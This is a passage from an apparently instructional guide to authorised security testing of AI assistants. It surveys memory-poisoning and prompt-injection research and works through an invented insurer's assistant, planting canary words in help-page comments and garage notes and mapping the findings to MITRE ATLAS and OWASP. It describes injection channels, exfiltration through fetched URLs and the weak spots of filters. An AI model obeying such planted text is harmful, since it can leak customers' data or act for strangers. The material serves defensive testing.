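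Across three agents, Dong and colleagues stored 98.2% of their records, and 76.8% of the attacks then produced the intended wrong reasoning. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions were idealised, since an agent in real use already has many genuine memories. They repeated the attack on a medical agent with an empty memory and again with six genuine entries, two of which concerned the targeted patient. With the genuine entries, success fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

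The objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Sunil and colleagues used two small models, one pair of patient numbers and one target question. Their agent also selected memories by counting the characters that differ between two questions, so genuine questions about the same patient easily displaced the false ones. An agent that compares meanings might behave differently. The results suggest that a tester should probe a copy of the assistant with a realistic amount of history, because an empty test account may exaggerate the risk.

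MINJA's more important assumption is that users share memory. Gao and colleagues reported that large providers keep each user's memories separate, but Dong and colleagues point out that many agent frameworks share memory, and that an attacker could take over someone's account where memory is separate. The second-account test largely settles whether an assistant shares memory between users. If a fact planted in one test account appears in the other, any customer can write to everyone's memory. Otherwise, MINJA is a much smaller concern than injection through email.

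A false memory can also compete with a true one. Piehl and colleagues studied systems that select memories by comparing vectors, as a retriever selects passages. The comparison doesn't depend on who wrote a memory or whether it is true, so a false memory will often be retrieved alongside a genuine one on the same subject. They report that their family of attacks, ER-MIA, can cause lasting errors with a single false memory per question. The attacker writes memories through normal interaction with the system, which raises the same question of access as MINJA.

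The tester can check this with her imaginary cottage by telling the assistant in a chat that the hall is green, then sending a test email that describes it as grey. In a new conversation, she asks what colour the hall is. If the assistant answers "grey", a stranger's email can override what the user said. If it mentions both colours and their sources, the user can at least notice the conflict.

### Links that pre-fill a prompt

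Some assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a website can offer a button that opens the assistant with a prompt already typed in, such as a request to summarise the page. The website's owner wrote the prompt, but the assistant receives it as if it came from the user.

Microsoft has found companies using such links to promote themselves, a practice it calls recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers collected 50 prompt samples from 31 organisations. The prompts were meant to make an assistant remember an organisation as a trusted source and favour it in later conversations. The samples don't show how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation.

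To test this channel, the tester makes a link containing a harmless question about lamps, with a code in the question, and opens it in a test account. She notes whether the text stays in the message box, where a user can read and delete it, or goes to the model at once. If the assistant has memory, she then tries a second link that mentions an invented preference and asks about that preference in a new conversation. The risk is greatest if the assistant sends the message automatically and saves the preference without telling her.

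### What a guardrail changes

A guardrail can protect a channel only if it checks the text that arrives there. If the operator filters only the user's messages, the customer's harmless question about a lamp passes, and a planted review then reaches the model unchecked. A second filter on the final output might catch a bad reply, but it runs too late to stop a tool call.

The tester should therefore record which texts a guardrail reads, next to each channel in her findings. If the guardrail is a word list, she can find this out with the blocked-word probes about the invented Brellowick lamp. For a classifier, the owner's settings are a more reliable source than outside tests.

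A filter that checks the right text may still miss an attack because it was designed to detect something else. Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on tasks where attacks were especially successful. Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks worked. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which classify unsafe chat content, reduced this to about 44%. Explicitly telling the model not to follow commands in outside content reduced it to 14.3%, although some models then did worse at their normal tasks. Outsiders can't easily see such instructions, so an assistant with no detectable guardrail may resist planted text better than one with a well-known filter.

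Filters built to detect injection also often miss it, especially when it is false information that contains no command. Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for injections in their messages. It detected 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as descriptions or polite requests. A dedicated filter, DataFilter, detected none of either kind. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the filter DataSentinel missed 91.59% of the MemGhost emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the agent's whole record of actions, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the Claude agent.

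For memory, checking entries both when they are saved and when they are retrieved seems more promising. Torres and colleagues built a defence that checks a memory's source, whether it contains directives and whether it contradicts trusted information. Its strictest version cut the GhostWriter attack's average overall success rate to below 12%, except on Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 20%. The researchers tested the defence against their own attack, so an independent test might give worse results.

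### When findings combine

A planted review can do little harm if the chatbot can only answer questions about lamps. It can do much more if the assistant also has private data and can act or send something. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a similar combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate with the outside world.

The table adds one component at a time to the furniture shop's chatbot.

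| The chatbot can | What planted text in a review could cause |
|---|---|
| Retrieve public reviews | Wrong or biased answers to customers |
| Also look up orders | A customer's address is now in the same input as a stranger's text |
| Also open web addresses or send email | The address could leave the shop |
| Also issue refunds | The shop could lose money |
| Also save memories | The effect could return in later conversations |

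The third row includes tools that look harmless, such as one that fetches web pages. It only reads, but the address it requests can carry private data to the receiving server. OpenAI checks unfamiliar links because of this risk. Link previews in a chat program could leak data in a similar way even if the assistant has no fetch tool.

A single component can meet all three conditions. An email assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and can send replies. Confirming full mailbox access is therefore a serious finding on its own.

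Uncertainty about the components also adds up. If a tester is 90% sure of each of three components and her errors are independent, she can be only 73% sure that all three are present ($0.9^3 = 0.729$). When the possible harm is serious, it makes sense to ask the owner about the least certain component before reporting the combination.

The components also have to work together. Some assistants use one model to read outside content and another, with no access to that content, to decide on actions. To check whether the shop's chatbot uses this separation, the tester asks it in one message to quote the code in her test review and give the delivery date of her test order. If one reply contains both, the review and the order data probably reached the same model, although a third model could have merged two separate answers. The test review contains no instructions, so this probe can't trigger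 an action.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, along with limits on what an agent can do, because every model in their competition eventually followed planted text. The owner can break a dangerous combination where the change is least disruptive. If customers value the reviews and need the order lookup, the owner might remove the tool that opens web addresses or require staff approval for each refund. The tester can then repeat the relevant probe in the test copy. For example, she can request a refund on an invented order and check that the payment record stays unchanged until a staff member approves the refund.

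## A complete assessment, from first query to report

Penhallow, an invented insurer, has a support assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about their cover and claims. The company hires a tester and gives her written permission to test from 7 to 25 September 2026, along with two test accounts with invented policies and a test copy of the system. She isn't told which components the assistant uses. A Penhallow engineer changes test records when she asks. All counts and rates in this case are invented.

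Before the first query, she defines four verdicts:

- **Shown:** a probability of at least 99%, with controls that rule out the other explanations she listed
- **Probable:** at least 80%, but short of "shown"
- **Undecided:** 20% to 80%, or lower if no control worked
- **Not found:** below 20%, and the same probe worked on a test copy that had the component

### The order of the tests

She begins by observing ordinary use, because this plants nothing that could affect later tests. Next she probes the base model, because its behavior on its own is the control for most other probes, including those for refusals. She then tests guardrails, because they can block later probes. She tests retrieval before tools because retrieval probes only read text, while a tool may change a record. She tests memory after both, so that the facts she plants for it can't turn up in their results. She tests injection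 channels last because she first needs to know which components exist.

The drawback of this order is that if the assistant has a memory she hasn't yet detected, it could carry an answer from one retrieval session into the next. She therefore checks whether answers change when the source changes, because a remembered answer would stay the same.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, gives a similar reason for testing controls under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise a tester can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

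### Observation, base model and guardrails

On 7 September, the tester reads Penhallow's website and finds a case study that names the model's developer. She then holds 20 ordinary conversations. The browser sends only her newest message and a conversation number, so the server probably keeps the history. The traffic contains no tool calls, but this hardly changes the probability that the assistant uses tools.

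Twelve of the 20 replies contain working links to Penhallow's public help pages. She expects this from 90% of assistants that read such pages and from 30% of those that don't, since an operator can put links in the system prompt. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises her estimate of the probability that the assistant reads the pages from 30% to 56%.

The next day, she sends 12 insurance questions to the assistant and to a set of candidate models. Two models from the developer in the case study give the closest match on ten questions, and a model from another company gives the closest match on the other two. In her trials on known assistants, such a result occurred in 64% of cases when the suspected developer was the right one and 8% when it was not. The ratio of 8 raises her confidence in that developer from 50% to 89%, which counts as "probable". She still can't tell which exact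 model the assistant uses, so she keeps all three as controls.

On 9 September, she asks 40 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as whether the policy covers her if she shoots a nail through a water pipe. Nine get the same reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that here." The three candidate models answer all 40 when given a plausible insurance prompt. She estimates the chance of this result at 60% with a filter and 5% without one, since a system prompt could also dictate a fixed sentence. The ratio of 12 raises her estimated probability of a guardrail from 60% to 95%. She writes down the sentence and checks that it didn't appear in the first two days' replies.

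### A figure that seemed to come from the claims manual

On 10 September, the tester asks in ten new conversations how long a customer has to report hail damage. The assistant answers "19 days" every time. The public help page gives 30 days, but the internal claims manual gives 19. In 30 attempts, none of the candidate models answers "19 days".

The assistant seems to retrieve passages from the manual. The tester estimates an 80% chance of this result if the assistant has a private document store and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so she raises her probability that it has one from 50% to 89%.

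Her plan also requires a canary. The engineer adds a sheet to the manual's folder that describes an invented type of cover and contains a random code and an invented word. On 14 September, neither the code nor the word appears in any of 20 conversations. A test copy connected to the same folder gives at least one of them in 18 of 20 conversations. The tester also repeats the hail question, and this time the assistant answers "30 days" in all ten conversations, although the manual still gives 19.

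The web server's log shows the reason for the change. The public page gave 19 days until Penhallow corrected it on 7 September. The assistant's software requested the page on 4 September and not again until 14 September, seconds after the tester's first hail question that day. The assistant has a tool that opens help pages and reuses stored copies. It was still using the copy from 4 September on the 10th but not on the 14th, so a copy lasts between six and ten days.

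The tester now has to correct her earlier calculation, which gave the "19 days" answer a ratio of 8. An assistant with an old copy of the page would have given that answer whether or not it also had a document store, so the ratio should be 1, and her belief in a document store returns to 50%. She allows a 5% chance that a working store would fail to produce either canary in 20 conversations, so the missing canaries lower her belief to 5%. If she had kept the ratio of 8, it would have been 29%. Her belief that the assistant has a page-reading tool rises from 56% to over 99%.

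If she had reported the manual as the source, Penhallow might have protected the wrong text. Only six employees can edit the manual, but any customer can comment on a help page. Customers also got the wrong deadline for several days because of the old copy. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to check that a correction reaches stored copies as well as the original document.

### A lookup that seemed to fail

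To test whether the assistant can look up claims, the engineer adds an eight-digit code to the test account's claim on 15 September and changes it during each conversation. The tester asks for the code in ten conversations, and the assistant never gives it. If the assistant used a lookup tool in 70% of such conversations, the chance of ten independent misses would be about six in a million. Taken at face value, the result practically rules out such a tool.

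But all ten replies are the sentence she wrote down on 9 September. A blocked reply doesn't show whether a lookup took place, so she discards the result. She asks instead for the name of the garage repairing the car, a name made of ordinary words. During each conversation, the engineer replaces one invented garage name with another. The assistant gives the new name in eight of ten conversations, and in none of the ten from the second account.

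She estimates a 90% chance of this result if the assistant has a lookup tool. Without one, the result is almost impossible, but she allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that she or the engineer made a mistake in setting up the test. The result is therefore 900 times as likely with a lookup tool as without one, which raises her probability that the assistant has one from 40% to 99.8%.

The database log shows that the assistant's software also read the claim record in nine of the ten blocked conversations. An output filter then stopped the replies because the claim code looked like a British bank account number, which has eight digits. In the test copy, the code appears in nine of ten replies with the filter off and in none with it on. The tester therefore changes the guardrail verdict from "probable" to "shown". These results don't explain why the question about the nail was blocked, so the tester lists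 that as unresolved.

If the assistant could pay claims, the same filter might show a customer a refusal after the payment had gone through. The OWASP AI Exchange applies the same reasoning to retrieval and counts it as a failure when a retriever returns passages the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't use them.

The tester also checks whether the assistant can open other websites. She first put the chance at 10%, then raised it to 30% after finding the help-page tool. In 30 conversations, she gives the assistant an address on her server, using new addresses in half and a page that has been public for months in the other half. The assistant doesn't visit the server in any of them. A test copy with an unrestricted page reader visits in 27 of 30. She allows a 20% chance that something would block a working tool every time, so she lowers her estimate to 8%.

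### Memory and channels

On 16 September, the tester uses one account to mention 12 randomly chosen details about an imaginary caravan and the other to have similar conversations without them. A week later, she asks 12 four-option multiple-choice questions from each account. The assistant gets five right on the first account and three on the second, which is the average for guessing.

Whether this result counts for or against memory depends on how good a memory she is testing for. If the assistant remembered 80% of details and guessed the rest, exactly five correct answers would be about 170 times less likely than with no memory. If it remembered only 20%, five would be 2.2 times as likely as with no memory. She initially gave memory a 20% chance. The result lowers that to about 0.1% for the good memory but raises it to 35% for the poor one, so she reports memory as undecided.

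| Component | Belief before | Belief after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the named developer | 50% | 89% | Probable |
| Guardrail | 60% | Over 99% | Shown |
| Tool that reads help pages | 30% | Over 99% | Shown |
| Private document store | 50% | 5% | Not found |
| Claims lookup | 40% | 99.8% | Shown |
| Tool that opens other websites | 10%, later 30% | 8% | Not found |
| Persistent memory | 20% | 35% (if poor) | Undecided |

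To test the channels, she uses an ordinary customer account to post a comment containing an invented word on the hail page. Penhallow has agreed to a date for deleting the comment. She waits until 24 September, when the stored copy must have expired, and then asks the assistant whether other customers have any tips. She also uses a test login for garage staff to enter a different word in the garage's note on the test claim.

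| Channel | Who can write to it | Word in the reply | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on help pages | Any customer | 6 of 10 | Customers who ask about that page |
| Garage's note on a claim | Staff at the repair garage | 9 of 10 | The customer who made the claim |
| Other websites | Anyone with a website | Tool not found | Nobody, if the tool is absent |
| Saved memories | Unknown | Not tested | Unknown |

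She waits until the text has arrived before testing whether the assistant obeys it. The test copy includes a comment with an instruction to end replies with "marigold", and one of 20 replies does. The true rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%. The OWASP AI Exchange advises reporting such rates instead of a single pass or fail, and warns against dismissing a rare outcome that could do serious harm.

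### Why "not found" is weaker than "absent"

A working component can seem to be missing. The tester would have reported the claims lookup as not found if she hadn't recognised the filter's sentence.

The 30 conversations without a visit to her server have a similar weakness. If they were independent, they would rule out, at the 95% level, a tool that the assistant uses in more than 9.5% of such conversations. They can't rule out a tool that only business customers have, because both test accounts have household policies. They also can't rule out a tool that Penhallow switches on the following week.

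This matters because the assessment's most reassuring conclusion depends on a "not found" result. A stranger's comment can reach a conversation that also contains claim data, but the data would be harder to steal if the assistant couldn't open outside addresses. The tester asks the engineer whether it can, and the engineer replies that the software blocks every address outside Penhallow's site. The tester records this as Penhallow's statement, separately from her test results.

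She also lists what she didn't test. Penhallow has an email address for claims, for example, but she doesn't have permission to test it, so she can't say whether an assistant reads the mail. The OWASP AI Exchange treats an untested route into the system as a finding, because readers may otherwise assume the route is safe.

### What the report contains

The report opens with the verdicts and the channel table. Each finding then has its own entry with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. This is the entry for the claims lookup:

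| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant can read the customer's claim record |
| Verdict | Shown (40% before, 99.8% after) |
| Date and accounts | 15 September 2026, test accounts A and B |
| Exact probe | "Which garage is repairing my car?" and nine other wordings, given in full in an appendix |
| Definition of a positive | The garage name that the engineer entered during the conversation |
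| Raw counts | Account A: 8 of 10. Account B: 0 of 10 |
| Discarded results | Ten requests for an eight-digit code, all blocked |
| Other explanations | Record loaded at login: ruled out by the change of name. Guessing: ruled out by the invented name and account B |
| Penhallow's evidence | Database log shows reads in nine of the ten blocked conversations |
| Unresolved | Whether the model requests the lookup or the software runs it for every message |

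The discarded results belong in the entry because, without them, another tester could repeat the same ten requests and conclude that the report is wrong. Listing Penhallow's evidence separately shows which findings an outsider could have reached without it.

The report also needs an expiry date. Suppose Penhallow makes a relevant change, such as a new model, prompt, tool or filter rule, once every 60 days on average and at random times. The chance that nothing has changed after $t$ days is

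$$P(\text{no change}) = e^{-t/60}$$

This is 61% after 30 days and 22% after 90. The tester recommends repeating a few of the most informative probes after 30 days and the full assessment after any major change. She also records the test copy's versions and settings, since its results apply to the live assistant only if these match.

### How MITRE and OWASP classify the findings

Penhallow's security team may want to compare these findings with others, so the tester adds codes from two public schemes. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, defines reconnaissance as gathering information, actively or passively, that could help an attacker plan. Any probe of the system itself counts as active scanning, even the tester's 20 ordinary conversations, so only her reading of the website was passive.

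| Step or finding | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Penhallow's website | Search Victim-Owned Websites (AML.T0003) | Demonstrated |
| Probing the assistant, including for guardrails | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Realized |
| Identifying the model's developer | Discover AI Model Family (AML.T0014) | Feasible |
| Looking for a document store | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | Demonstrated |
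| Finding the claims lookup | Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Demonstrated |
| Customer comments as a channel | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Demonstrated |
| Garage's note as a channel | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Feasible |
| Memory as a possible channel | Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Demonstrated |

The maturity grade applies to the technique in general, not to Penhallow in particular. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), it describes the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. The garage's note falls under a technique graded only "feasible", yet the tester's word reached the model in nine of ten conversations.

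Which MITRE entry applies to a channel depends on who controls the source. MITRE would classify a planted instruction on an attacker's own website as Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). If the lookup tool itself had been made to return false results, the entry would be AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). MITRE's active scanning entry also covers emailing a company's service addresses and checking the replies for signs of an AI agent. A tester with wider permission could start on the claims inbox this way.

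Reports should give the ATLAS version they use, here 2026.07, because technique names change between versions. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* calls AML.T0080 "Memory Poisoning". In version 2026.07, the same code is AI Agent Context Poisoning, with memory as one of its subdivisions.

OWASP has a separate testing guide, first released in November 2025 according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* groups its tests under application, model, infrastructure and data. The first six application tests look for weaknesses, not components, so finding the claims lookup is preparation for them. Both open channels belong under AITG-APP-02, indirect prompt injection. The second account's failed attempts to get the garage's name cover a small part of AITG-APP-03, sensitive data leaks. A tool that could pay or cancel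 claims would come under AITG-APP-06, which tests the limits on an agent's behaviour.

Neither set of codes ranks the findings by urgency. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering, for agents, how much the system can do on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it. By these criteria, both of Penhallow's open channels would be more serious if the assistant could also pay claims. The comments deserve attention first because any customer can write one and many others may receive it.

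### Does keeping the stack secret help?

Penhallow could respond to the report by trying to hide its components better. Operators who do this argue that secrecy slows attackers down, and MITRE's advice partly supports them. MITRE recommends that organisations limit the technical information they publish about their AI systems, because attackers can use it to choose targets and tailor attacks. It also recommends limiting how many queries each user can send, so that discovering how a system behaves is slower and more expensive.

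The researchers who identify hidden components are more sceptical. Pasquini and colleagues argue that effective countermeasures against a well-resourced attacker may be difficult or impossible to build. *The TellTail of Embeddings* concludes that hiding the embedding model adds little security and may give operators a false sense of safety. Hiding the model also prevents customers from checking that they are getting the one they were promised.

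LLMmap sends only eight queries, so a query limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary customers. A limit of 50 messages a day would spread TellTail's answer-only test, which used 190 queries, over four days. MITRE accepts that limits may not help against attacks that need few requests, and warns that attackers may spread their queries over several accounts.

Operators can hide an assistant's components to some extent. The hardened system prompt in Siposova's tests made the exact model much harder to identify, and one of the two defences that Jiang and colleagues tried weakened RAG-ID's token-probability method. Researchers who doubt that hiding works also have an interest in showing that their tools work, and they studied only the base model and the retriever, not the whole stack.

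Tools are harder to hide than models because customers need to use them. An assistant that tells a customer which garage has her car reveals that it can read her claim. Penhallow can hide the database's name, but it can't hide the lookup without withdrawing the service. An attacker may not need the name. Anyone who guesses that the assistant reads the help pages can post a comment there without knowing which model will read it.

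Restricting who can write to a source still works after an attacker learns about the restriction. In the test copy, the engineer removes comments from the help pages before the assistant reads them. The tester's word then appears in none of ten replies, compared with six of ten on the live site. Even a customer who knows exactly how the page reader works can no longer add text to what it reads. However, the assistant also loses other customers' useful tips.

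Penhallow can't close the garage's note in the same way, because the assistant needs it to answer questions about repairs, so it has to restrict what the assistant may do. MITRE recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and no more than the user has when it acts for that user. It also advises limiting tool calls once untrusted text has entered the model's input. The limit should last beyond the current turn, because planted instructions can be written to take effect later. MITRE also recommends that a person approve actions with serious consequences, although it acknowledges that this adds work.

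Even with these restrictions, a dishonest employee with permission to edit a help page can plant text there, and staff who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. But the restrictions reduce the damage even when secrecy has failed, so they should come first. Penhallow can still keep its filter rules and any open channels confidential while it fixes them, since this has little effect on customers and may give it more time.
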